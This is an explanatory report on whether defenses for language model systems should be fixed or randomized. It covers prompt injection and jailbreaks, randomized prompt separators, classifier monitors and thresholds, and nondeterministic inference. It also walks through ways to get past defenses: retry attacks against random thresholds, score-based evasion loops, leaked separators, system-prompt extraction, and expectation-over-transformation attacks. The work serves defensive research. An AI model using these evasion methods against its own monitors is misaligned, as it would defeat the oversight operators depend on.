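# Deterministic and Randomized Defenses for Language Model Systems Under Attack

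## Where a defense can be fixed or random

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies usually surround the model with instructions, filters and permission checks to make the chatbot, coding assistant or email agent that people use. Some people try to make these systems do what the operator has forbidden, and the parts of a system meant to stop them are its defenses.

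The two main forms of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get around the restrictions on a model's output. A prompt injection is text that overrides the application developer's instructions to the model. A third party can plant it in a web page or email that the model later processes for someone else.

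A deterministic defense always returns the same decision for the same input. A randomized defense's decision also depends on a random draw, normally a fresh one for each query. Engineers can replay and test a deterministic defense, but an attacker with enough queries can learn which inputs get past it. A randomized defense is harder to learn, but it sometimes allows an input that it blocked earlier.

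### The layers of a defended system

The innermost layer is the model's own training. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but the responses normally involve chance, even when nobody intends it as a defense, because each token is picked at random according to weighted probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how even those probabilities are. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most likely token.

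Random sampling can determine whether a model refuses a request. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures and with five seeds each. (A seed is a number that determines a program's random draws.) Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different outcomes across the 20 runs, where the possible outcomes were refusal, partial answer and full compliance. These requests were concentrated among the doubtful cases. The outcome varied for 89% of the requests for copyrighted text and for none of the 15 requests about self-harm. These models are small, so the rates may not apply to the largest ones.

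An application pastes the user's request or a retrieved document into a prompt template. Many templates put markers around this untrusted text and tell the model not to obey any instructions between them. An attacker who knows the closing marker can type it and then write as if he were the developer, which is a good reason to make the markers unpredictable. Microsoft (2025) uses randomized markers in one mode of Spotlighting, its technique for setting untrusted text apart. Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, the method of *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025), randomizes both the markers and the system prompt. For each request, the program picks a pair of markers at random from a prepared set and wraps the user's input in them. It then picks one of several system prompts at random and writes the chosen markers into it.

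Monitors are separate classifiers or models that read inputs or outputs and flag or block some of them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the design Anthropic built for production use. A linear probe, a very small classifier that works on the model's internal activations, screens every exchange. Exchanges it flags go to a second stage that combines the probe with a larger classifier. Because the probe's flag triggers this second stage rather than a refusal, the designers can accept many false alarms from it.

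A monitor flags a text when its score reaches a threshold that the operator chooses. For one of their earlier versions, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs; the final system flags 0.05% of production traffic. The threshold is a compromise between annoyed users and missed attacks, and a slightly different number would usually do about as well, so the operator could draw it at random from nearby values. The operator could also pick a monitor at random from a group, or randomly alter the text before scoring it. Randomized smoothing extends the last idea by taking a vote over many randomly altered copies of the input.

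The outermost layer consists of access rules, written in ordinary code, that determine which files an agent may open, where it may send data, and which actions need a person's approval. When the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that injected text could send out a user's data in the web address of an image, Microsoft blocked that route outright. An operator could randomize such rules, for example by inspecting one transaction in ten, but this has little benefit when a check takes little compute and always gives the right answer.

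Microsoft divides its layers into "probabilistic" and "deterministic" defenses, but it uses these terms differently from the way they are used above. It calls a defense deterministic if it guarantees that a particular attack will fail, and probabilistic if it lowers the odds of success but may miss some attacks. It classes its injection classifier, Prompt Shields, as probabilistic, even though a classifier with frozen weights and a fixed threshold makes the same mistake on the same text every time. Microsoft prefers guarantees where it can get them, but concedes that detecting indirect prompt injection deterministically is still an open problem. Its separate developer guidance recommends combining both kinds of defense. The argument over randomness is therefore mostly about templates and monitors, the layers where no guarantee is available.

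### A monitor and its random twin

Take a monitor that gives each text a score from 0 to 1 and flags it at 0.5 or above. Its random twin computes the same scores but draws a new threshold for each query, uniformly between 0.4 and 0.6. A text passes the twin when the threshold lands above its score *s*, so for scores inside the band

P(pass) = (0.6 − *s*) / 0.2.

An attack that scores 0.49 always passes the fixed monitor and passes the randomized monitor 55% of the time. An attack that scores 0.51 never passes the fixed monitor but passes the randomized one 45% of the time. Both monitors pass everything below 0.4 and flag everything at 0.6 or above.

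Randomizing a detector's threshold does not make the detector stricter. If scores are spread evenly across the band from which the threshold is drawn, the random and fixed versions flag the same share of texts. The difference is that a text's chance of being flagged changes gradually across the band instead of jumping at a single score. Whether that helps depends on how an attacker could exploit the gradual change or the jump.

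### Four kinds of variation

People use "random" for several arrangements that behave quite differently under attack.

A defense that makes a *fresh draw for each query* checks the same text against a new threshold each time it is sent. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) formally defines a randomized classifier this way, as an algorithm that samples new randomness each time it labels an input. Only this arrangement is fully open to the retry attack, in which someone resends the same input until the defense lets it through.

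*Periodic rotation* would draw a new threshold once a day, for instance at midnight. Between changes the monitor is deterministic, and anything an attacker learns about it stays true until the next change. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested a related defense on image classifiers, which stepped through a repeating list of between one and a hundred seeds. A repeating list is weaker than true rotation in one respect, because old settings come back.

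With a *secret that stays fixed*, the operator draws a random value once, such as a threshold of 0.537, and keeps it. An attacker gains nothing by repeating a query but may gradually learn the threshold by varying the query. Lucas and colleagues made deterministic versions of random defenses in a similar way, by resetting the program to the same seed before every prediction. Such a seed can be public or secret. A more elaborate version, the keyed defense, computes the threshold from the input and a secret key, so different texts face different thresholds but any one text always faces the same one.

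Real systems mix fixed and random parts. Polymorphic Prompt Assembling draws separators at random for each request, but from a fixed pool, so an attacker can use a leaked separator whenever it is drawn again. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) replaces the pool with a new pair generated for every request, which confines a leak to one request. In the paper's tests on Llama-3.3-70B, one of 16 injection texts extracted the separators at a rate of 47% with the pool and 0% with the new scheme. Against another text, which disguised its words with digits and used an urgent tone, the new scheme substantially reduced the attack success rate, from 88% to 38%, but did not stop the attack.

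*Accidental variation* is the only one of these that nobody chose. Computers round when they add, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, adding 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracting that number gives 0, but subtracting the huge number from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in a batch, and the batch size affects how the graphics processor splits up its sums. If two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks, and therefore the text that follows.

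In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab replaced the routines whose results depended on batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the replacement routines increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

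Fixing the seed does not make output reproducible. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the random sampling, and that controlling the rounding requires serving software whose results do not depend on the batch. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports sparse divergences across thousands of fixed-seed completions from OpenAI's interface, concentrated at a small number of token positions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building batch-independent computation into SGLang, a widely used serving program, but operators have to switch it on. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (November 2026) still treats irreproducible output at temperature 0 as normal.

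The effect on monitors is small. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained probes on three models and compared each probe's verdicts between runs that differed only in batch size, numerical precision or, in some comparisons, hardware. On identical prompts, 0.076% of verdicts changed. When the probes read text the model was generating, 12.9% of verdicts changed if the two runs had produced different words, and 0.12% to 0.15% changed if the words matched. The probes classified film reviews and spam, not attacks, but the pattern is probably general. The verdicts that changed were for examples within rounding distance of the decision boundary, the line between what a classifier allows and what it blocks.

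So rounding noise is a poor defense. In the running example, it might push a text's score from 0.4999 to 0.5001 when the system is busy, but it would rarely change the decision on an attack that scores 0.49. It can still prevent an exact replay of a past decision.

### What the attacker knows and sees

NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Such an attacker can compute which change to an input will lower its score the most. A black-box attacker has little or no inside knowledge and works by sending queries.

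Black-box attackers differ in what the system returns to them. A *score-based* attacker receives numbers. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) describes the usual loop against classifiers, in which the attacker measures the margin by which the correct label leads its nearest rival, tries a small change to the input, keeps the change if the margin shrinks, and stops when the margin turns negative. Against the example monitor, the attacker would watch a text's score fall from 0.58 to 0.55 to 0.49. A *decision-based* attacker learns only whether each input was blocked or allowed, and has to use those answers to search along the decision boundary. This is slower but can still work. NIST notes that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. The random threshold does nothing against a score-based attacker, because it adds noise only to the decision.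 To hide the score, the operator would have to perturb it or keep it private.

An *adaptive* attacker knows how the defense works, though not its secret draws or keys, and designs the attack around it. Such an attacker may be score-based or decision-based, because the term describes only what the attacker knows about the defense. Fu and colleagues attacked AAA, an image-classifier defense that distorts the reported scores so that progress often looks like failure. Their attacker tries to lower the reported margin until it stalls, then tries to raise it, and keeps alternating. This cut the classifier's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%. Sharad and colleagues studied three randomized image defenses and found that randomness helped against attackers with partial or no knowledge of the system. Attackers with full knowledge defeated all three, although more randomness made them work harder.

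Security design normally follows Kerckhoffs's principle, which Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883 and which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. For a monitor that draws its threshold at random between 0.4 and 0.6, this means assuming that the attacker knows the range but not the value drawn. A monitor with a fixed threshold has no key, so it must hold up even when the attacker knows its threshold. Operators usually keep a monitor's weights private, but weights make a bad key because replacing them after a leak means retraining. A good key is random, has too many possible values to guess, and is very easy to change. A single hidden threshold in a narrow range is a bad key because an attacker can guess it.

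Lucas and colleagues hold that defenses facing attackers with full knowledge should avoid randomness where possible, because it gives persistent attackers extra chances and makes weaknesses harder to find in testing. Yang (2018) took the opposite view for spam filters and intrusion detectors in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, arguing that defenders should randomize both the training and the use of a detector so that evaders cannot guess what it relies on. A keyed defense is a middle position. It always gives the same answer to the same text, but nobody without the key can predict that answer.

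## The case for fixed defenses: decisions that can be replayed and audited

Determinism helps mainly after something has gone wrong, because investigators can reproduce the decision. Suppose a monitor blocks a nurse's question about insulin doses, which scored 0.53 against a threshold of 0.5, and the nurse complains. If the operator kept the text and the version of the monitor, an investigator can rerun the question and get the same result. The investigator can then delete a sentence, or replace the word "overdose", and see whether the monitor still blocks the question. If the monitor instead draws its threshold uniformly at random between 0.4 and 0.6, it lets the unedited question through on 35% of reruns, so a single changed verdict is weak evidence that an edit made the difference. Logging each draw would solve much of this, but only if the operator had started doing so before the complaint.

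Developers probably rerun old cases far more often than investigators do. When a developer changes a fixed monitor and reruns the same cases, the change caused every verdict that differs from before. With a random monitor, some verdicts would have differed anyway, so the developer has to run the doubtful cases many times to distinguish mistakes from random variation.

Another argument for fixed defenses is fairness, because identical inputs should be treated the same way. A fixed monitor gives the same answer to two customers who send the same text, and gives it again if one of them appeals. A random monitor may block one customer and not the other, and the operator can give no reason except the random draw. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about classifiers in general, arguing that the same input should get the same label every time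 when the decision is pivotal. The paper also gives a general method for converting a randomized classifier into a deterministic one that is just as robust, so randomness is still acceptable as a starting point.

The fairness argument is only partly convincing. Two people rarely send exactly the same text. A fixed monitor gives opposite answers to texts that score 0.499 and 0.501, which may differ only by a comma, while a random threshold gives them almost the same chance of passing. A fixed monitor also repeats its mistakes, so the nurse's question will fail every time until somebody changes the monitor or overrides it.

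A fixed classifier is also easier to analyze mathematically. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a formal check of three guard classifiers, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B and trained to detect toxic text. The check takes a region of inputs that should count as harmful and determines whether the classifier's score stays above the threshold everywhere in it. All three classifiers had holes, or points where the score did not stay above the threshold, in every configuration of regions tested. A hole may not correspond to any text that someone could type. The check is still useful to an auditor because it can show that a region has no holes, which testing one text at a time cannot do.

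### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act does not impose a legal duty to make decisions reproducible, even in the two articles that come closest.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, meaning those used in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, or built into regulated products, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. An operator could log all of this for a randomized system too, because the article does not require that anyone be able to rerun a decision and get the same result.

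Article 15 requires systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects. This most naturally means that the level of performance must hold steady. A monitor that misses 2% of attacks every month would meet that requirement even if it missed different ones each time. The article also calls for resilience against "inconsistencies", and a lawyer might argue that a monitor that gives different verdicts on identical text falls short. But it also calls for measures against inputs designed to make a model err, so a defender could cite it in favor of randomness if randomness made evasion harder.

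Neither article applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed areas of use and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Most chatbots and coding assistants are probably not high-risk systems under the Act anyway. The case for replay therefore has to rest on its practical value.

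### How many test runs a random monitor needs

Part of that value is cheaper testing. Suppose a tester wants to show that a monitor misses a particular attack less than 1% of the time, and can see only whether the monitor blocks it. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of *n* blocks in a row would be 0.99 to the power *n*. To have 95% confidence that the rate is lower, the tester needs enough runs that such a streak would happen by luck at most 5% of the time:

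0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

To show with 95% confidence that a randomized monitor misses a given attack less than 1% of the time, a tester must run the attack 299 times and see the monitor catch it every time. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 runs. A truly deterministic monitor needs one run per attack. For a file of 1,000 known attacks, that means 1,000 runs instead of the 299,000 needed for the 1% threshold, and the developer has to repeat the tests after every update.

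A tester who can see the scores needs only one run against the random threshold, not 299. That run gives the score, and the formula for the threshold then gives the exact chance of passing. An attack that scores 0.598, for example, gets through 1% of the time. The 299 runs are necessary when the tester sees only verdicts, or when the randomness comes before the score, such as when the monitor randomly alters the text.

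The calculation also applies only to a single input. To estimate the average miss rate over a population of attacks, a tester can draw 299 attacks at random and run each one once. If the monitor catches them all, the tester can be 95% confident that the average miss rate is below 1%, whether the monitor is fixed or random. Determinism saves effort when the tester cares about a specific text, such as a known attack or the input behind a disputed decision or an old bug. Even then, the tester can't conclude from a single run that the monitor would give the same result if one character of the text changed.

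### Why a fixed monitor can still change its answer

The word "truly" in the calculation matters because rounding can make a monitor built on a language model give different results for the same input, even with frozen weights, a fixed threshold and a temperature of 0.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, give an example of how batch size changes the order of addition. A graphics processor has to add four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, for one request. If the request is alone in its batch, using one unit would leave part of the chip idle, so the program splits the sum between two units and computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). If the batch has four requests, the chip has enough work without splitting the sum, and one unit adds the four numbers from left to right. The two totals can differ in the last digits.

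Thinking Machines Lab showed that when a language model answers requests, the variation comes from the other requests the server is handling, not from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, as engineers often assumed. The same calculation on the same batch gives exactly the same bits each time. The server is deterministic if its input includes everyone's requests, but a single user cannot see or control the other requests. An investigator who replays a decision when the server is less busy is therefore giving it a different input, even if the text is the same.

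The lab had to rewrite the three kinds of operation that sum many numbers, which are normalization, matrix multiplication and attention, so that the program would add in the same order whatever the batch size. The changes removed all the variation in its September 2025 experiment. The first version more than doubled the running time in the lab's speed test, and a better attention routine reduced the increase to about 62%.

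### What repeatability costs

LMSYS later reduced the average slowdown from repeatable output to about 34% in its serving program, SGLang. SGLang also lets users attach a seed to each request, so that even random sampling above temperature 0 repeats exactly. LMSYS still recommended the repeatable mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single request for a repeatable answer slows a server. The server produced 931 tokens per second with eleven ordinary requests, but only 415 when one of the eleven required determinism, because the whole batch had to use slower routines. Their alternative generates text the fast way, then rechecks it in fixed-size blocks and redoes anything that does not match. Only the requests that need repeatability go through this check. They suggest the method for tasks such as evaluation and auditing.

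This selective approach has limited use for a monitor. A replay reproduces a decision only if the server made the original decision in the repeatable mode, and an operator does not know in advance which decisions somebody will question. The safe choice is to run the monitor in that mode for all traffic, but Zhao and colleagues found that the method of Gond and colleagues is then slower than the standard remedy.

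Zhao and colleagues found that the standard remedy reduced throughput by up to 74% on big models. Their system, CoRun, keeps the fast routines but processes each prompt separately, then generates text in batches of constant size, filling empty places with dummy entries. It produced 15% to 324% more output than the standard remedy. *BlockLock* (2026) similarly fixes the size and shape of the batch and leaves the routines unchanged.

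These figures are for writing long answers. A monitor may return only one word, so it spends most of its time reading, and CoRun's slowest part is reading prompts one at a time. It is therefore unclear how much repeatability would slow a monitor. But a monitor is usually much smaller than the model it guards, and many operators could probably accept slowing it by a third.

Anyone who relies on a serving program's repeatable mode should check that it gives identical results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the repeatable modes of SGLang and vLLM, two widely used serving programs. The tests compared, bit by bit, the numbers a model assigns to every possible next token while changing the batch, the way the server split up long prompts, and its reuse of earlier calculations. With Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four configurations matched in every comparison. With Gemma3-4B, all four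 had mismatches in every kind of test, and vLLM's mode matched in none of 90 comparisons when the server split the prompt differently. Such mismatches are often too small to change the output, and Qin and colleagues do not necessarily regard them as bugs. Their own engine, which comes with a computer-checked proof, matched in all 5,488 comparisons. It generated text faster than vLLM's repeatable mode but slower than SGLang's.

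CoRun's guarantee holds only for the same model weights, hardware, software and division of work between processors. An operator who has bought new chips may therefore be unable to reproduce a borderline verdict from years earlier.

### How often model-based judges change their verdict

Whether any of this is worthwhile depends on how often verdicts change. Most measurements of that come from judges, models that compare or grade other models' answers and, like monitors, turn a text into a verdict.

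Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times on identical inputs, at temperature 0 and with the model version held constant. On a benchmark of 500 user prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%, and the least stable judge changed 9.7%. The changes were concentrated on close calls. Where Gemini's verdicts changed at all, they changed in about 40% of cases. All four judges ran on Google's cloud, and Ayyagari did not isolate the causes.

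Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found that two small OpenAI judges departed from their own majority verdict 13.6% of the time at the default temperature. At temperature 0, the rates were 2.8% for one and 7.9% for the other. These figures may be too high for present purposes, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between trials and chose answers of similar quality. At the default temperature, it took an average of eleven trials for a majority vote to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from fifty trials. An investigator trying to establish such a judge's usual verdict would need a similar number of reruns.

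Decision models are closer to the example monitor because they return a choice with a probability instead of writing text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports running one such model, Jev, five times on a set of graded chemistry answers. About 3% of the items changed verdict at least once, and all of them had average probabilities within 0.1 of the 0.5 threshold. A language model used as a judge gave consistent verdicts on only 71 of 82 items. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports sending 50 items twice to each of five decision models. Four made the same choice both times on every item, and the fifth did so on 96% of items.

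In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, the models' probabilities changed more than their choices did. One model returned the same probabilities for two identical requests. For the others, the average shift was 0.007 to 0.039, and the largest single shift was 0.111. Rounding barely affected the small probes that Khatri studied, but a shift of 0.039 could easily move an attack's score from 0.49 to above 0.5. Some hosted monitors may therefore already be slightly random, possibly without their operators knowing.

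For monitors themselves, the best evidence comes from *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), which tested 33 of them. It ran most of the content-moderation systems five times, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. The standard deviation of a system's accuracy never exceeded 0.74 percentage points. This suggests that average accuracy is stable across runs. It is weaker evidence about individual decisions, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average and the test set deliberately excluded borderline content.

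Waibl and colleagues found bigger changes when they compared their results with a run from about six months earlier. The share of harmless inputs that Lakera Guard, a commercial monitor, wrongly flagged had risen from 16.0% to 20.3%, probably because the vendor updated it. When GPT-5.2 was used as a monitor, its detection rate for harmful inputs had fallen by 4.3 percentage points, for reasons they could not identify. They write that "a pinned model identifier does not pin the serving stack". Operators who rent a monitor can therefore lose the ability to replay decisions even if they change nothing themselves.

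Larsen found that refusals still varied at temperature 0, where 5% to 12% of harmful requests switched between refusal and compliance across seeds. Some of this variation came from the judge that classified the responses, which alone accounted for at least 9 of one model's 81 switches.

Since the changes cluster near the decision boundary, average rates probably understate the problem for attacks. Ordinary users seldom write texts that score close to the threshold, but an attacker who adjusts a prompt until it passes will end up there. Most audits, however, do not need an exact replay. If the operator logs scores as well as verdicts, an investigator who finds 0.502 in the log and gets 0.498 on the rerun can see that the case was borderline and that nothing is broken. Logging scores adds almost no overhead and is worth doing whether or not the operator uses repeatable arithmetic.

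### Rules enforced in code

Ordinary code avoids nearly all of these difficulties. For example, a rule might allow an email agent to send attachments only to addresses in the user's contacts. The program compares two strings, so it gives the same answer on any hardware and at any load. An auditor can read the rule in a minute. If every outgoing email has to pass through the check, an injected instruction cannot bypass it. Such a check is deterministic in Microsoft's sense, which means it guarantees that a particular attack will fail.

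*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a design that extends this idea to a whole agent. Suppose a user asks the agent to forward the latest invoice to the user's accountant. One model receives only this request and writes a short program that finds the invoice, looks up the address and sends the email. A second model reads the untrusted emails and extracts details from them, but has no access to tools. Ordinary code then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before every action. If a malicious email causes the second model to return the attacker's address, the policy check stops the invoice from being sent there because the address came from an untrusted email.

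CaMeL completed fewer tasks than an undefended system, 77% against 84%, on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for agents. It also requires someone to write the policies. The design protects the system's actions but not the accuracy of what it reports, so a malicious email can still make the second model report the wrong amount on an invoice.

The most striking numbers in favor of coded rules come from an April 2026 experiment. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets in a model's system prompt and had another model try to extract them, with ten attacks per round and up to 500 rounds. The attacker kept the most successful prompts, rewrote them and tried again. Of the nine configurations, the only two with no leaks were those with an output filter in application code, which blocked any response containing pieces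 of the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (They describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would make 30,000, so the figure probably covers the filter alone.)

In the longer runs, every defense that relied on the model following instructions failed when used alone. Security instructions in the prompt lasted 49 rounds before a serious leak, and marking off the user's text lasted 84. Repeating the security rules at both ends of the prompt lasted longest, at 277 rounds. Combining all the defenses except the output filter worked better, with 23 minor leaks in 5,000 attacks.

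The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter and the program that counted leaks both searched for literal text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both would miss a secret that the model encoded or spelled out letter by letter. A score of zero was therefore close to guaranteed, and the experiment mainly shows that the filter did what its code specified. Several members of the team also work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing, and the paper recommends its product.

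The first configuration to fail, after 39 rounds, screened incoming prompts with fixed patterns and a model-based classifier. The patterns were as deterministic as the output filter, but they had to cover every way of asking for a secret, while the filter only had to look for a short list of strings. Code is reliable when the forbidden thing has an exact definition, such as a recipient outside the company, a payment above $100 or a file in a certain folder. "Reveals the password in any form" has no such definition, and neither does "helps someone build a weapon" or "tries to manipulate the agent". A programmer can write a rule that approximates one of these, but an attacker then only needs a phrasing that the rule does not cover.

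Operators have to use a model for such questions, and making its answers repeatable does not make them correct. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports a test of Llama Guard 3, a widely available safety classifier. It missed 15% of a curated set of violations and 46% of the injections in AgentDojo, and wrongly blocked about a tenth of harmless cases in both. A repeatable version would miss the same 46% every time. Code is better used here to limit the damage. For example, a model can judge whether an email looks like fraud, while a coded rule still requires a person's approval before the agent pays anyone new.

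## The case for fixed defenses: no free retries and no hidden weaknesses

Lucas and colleagues' main argument against randomness is that it allows retry attacks, in which someone resends a blocked text in the hope that another random draw will let it through. They call this weakness the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking for something until a parent gives in.

The attack takes no skill. The attacker doesn't need to see scores, understand the defense or improve the text between attempts, and only has to notice when an attempt works. Suppose a random defense makes the right decision on a text with probability *p*, and each draw is independent. The chance that it is right *N* times running is *p*ᴺ, so the chance that it fails at least once is

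1 − *p*ᴺ.

With *p* = 0.99 and *N* = 100, the defense fails at least once 63% of the time. In the running example, with a threshold drawn between 0.4 and 0.6, an attack that scores 0.598 has *p* = 0.99. An attack that scores 0.51 passes on 45% of tries, so it has a 99.7% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. A monitor with its threshold fixed at 0.5 would block both attacks on every try.

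Retries help an attacker only when a text's score falls inside the band, because a text that scores 0.6 or more never passes. An attacker who never gives up will eventually get any text below 0.6 through, so against this attacker the random threshold protects no better than a threshold fixed at 0.6. But it still flags about as many ordinary texts as a threshold fixed at 0.5, if scores are spread evenly across the band.

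### What the proof establishes

Lucas and colleagues say that a random classifier is always more vulnerable to a persistent attacker than its deterministic version. In their proof, they conclude that *p*ᴺ can never exceed *q*, the chance that the deterministic version is right.

This is not true for every input. A fixed defense is either always right about a text or always wrong, so for any one text *q* is 1 or 0. Suppose an operator draws a threshold once, gets 0.56 and keeps it. An attack that scores 0.55 will then pass every time. A monitor that draws a new threshold for each query would do better on this text, blocking the attack on 75% of tries and three times in a row 42% of the time.

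The inequality holds on average. Before the operator draws the fixed setting, its chance of being right about a given text is *p*, the same as the random version's chance on a single try. Since *p*ᴺ is never larger than *p*, the fixed version is at least as likely to survive *N* tries. This also holds for the average over a large set of inputs, unless the operator happens to draw a setting that is bad for many of them.

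Even this average measures only whether the attacker succeeds at least once. The expected number of successes in *N* tries is *N*(1 − *p*) whether the monitor draws a new setting for each try or draws one setting and keeps it. Suppose an attacker emails the same injection to 1,000 people whose assistants all use the same monitor, and *p* is 0.99. If the monitor draws a new setting for each email, about ten get through. If it uses one setting for all of them, there is a 99% chance that none get through and a 1% chance that all do.

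The choice between a fixed and a random monitor depends on how the harm grows with the number of successful attacks. If one success is enough to do the full harm, for example by revealing a password to the company's whole network, the fixed monitor is much safer. If the harm is proportional to the number of successes, as with spam, the two are equal on average, and an operator who most wants to avoid a total failure might prefer the random one. Lucas and colleagues assume an attacker who needs one success and can query the system cheaply and without risk. This assumption fits many jailbreakers, but it fails when the operator suspends accounts after a few flagged attempts.

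### Fixing the noise in three image defenses

Lucas and colleagues tested the retry attack on randomized smoothing using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. To estimate *p* for each test image, they classified 100,000 noisy copies, shuffled the results into groups, and counted the most common answer in each group as one prediction. Their deterministic version reused the same noise for every prediction, so its accuracy stayed the same however often the attacker tried. The random version's accuracy fell with more tries, even with 100 copies per vote, as in the original defense.

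Voting reduces the benefit of retrying but doesn't remove it. If a model classifies 60% of an image's noisy copies correctly, a vote of 101 copies is right about 98% of the time. Over 100 tries, the chance of at least one wrong vote is still more than 85%.

Their other experiments tested whether randomness helps against a white-box attacker even without retries. The attack was projected gradient descent, in which the attacker computes the gradient, which shows how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error, and moves every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. The attacker repeats this many times while keeping the total change too small for a person to notice. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still gets right.

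For randomized smoothing, the fixed and random versions had the same robust accuracy once the vote included about five copies. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the voting, not from the attacker's ignorance of the noise. They acknowledge that fixing the noise has a theoretical drawback. Randomized smoothing normally comes with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no attack within stated limits changes the decision. The certificate no longer holds if the attacker knows the noise in advance and can design the attack around it.

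The result was similar for an energy-based defense, which adds random noise to an image and then adjusts it step by step to look more like the model's training data. The fixed and random versions performed nearly the same, whether the defense processed one, two or five noisy copies of the image.

The result was different for DiffPure, which adds noise to drown out the attacker's changes and then removes the noise with a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators. Its robust accuracy was 67% when it used the same noise every time, 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns, and 88% when it was fully random. Three patterns were enough to match the fully random version.

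Lucas and colleagues stress that the fixed version kept 76% of the random version's robustness, so most of the protection must come from removing the noise. But fixing the noise raised the share of images the classifier got wrong under attack from 12% to 33%. That partly contradicts their thesis that making a defense deterministic does not weaken it.

An attacker who knows that DiffPure alternates between two patterns can look for a change to the image that works against both. The jump from 67% to 83% therefore probably came from an attack that didn't account for the alternation, so it doesn't show that the randomness was a good defense.

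### Why random defenses look strong in tests

An attack that follows the gradient fails if the gradient is useless, even when the classifier has many weaknesses. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identifies several ways a defense can make the gradient useless. The defense may include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding, or a chain of calculations so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. It may also be random, so that a gradient computed under one draw is wrong for the next. The paper examined nine defenses presented at a leading 2018 conference as secure against white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

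Their method for random defenses is expectation over transformation (EOT), which attacks the average over draws. If *t* is a random alteration of the input *x*, and *f* is the classifier, the attacker uses the fact that

∇ E[*f*(*t*(*x*))] = E[∇ *f*(*t*(*x*))].

In words, the gradient of the average output is the average of the gradients. At each step the attacker draws perhaps 30 random alterations, computes the gradient under each one, averages the gradients and changes the image accordingly. The finished image fools the classifier under most draws, so the attacker does not have to predict which alteration the defense will make. (Attackers who can only send queries can repeat them to average away some of the noise.) One of the seven defenses randomly rescaled each image. Its designers had reported that this made the classifier much more robust, but Athalye and colleagues reduced the classifier's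 accuracy to 0%.

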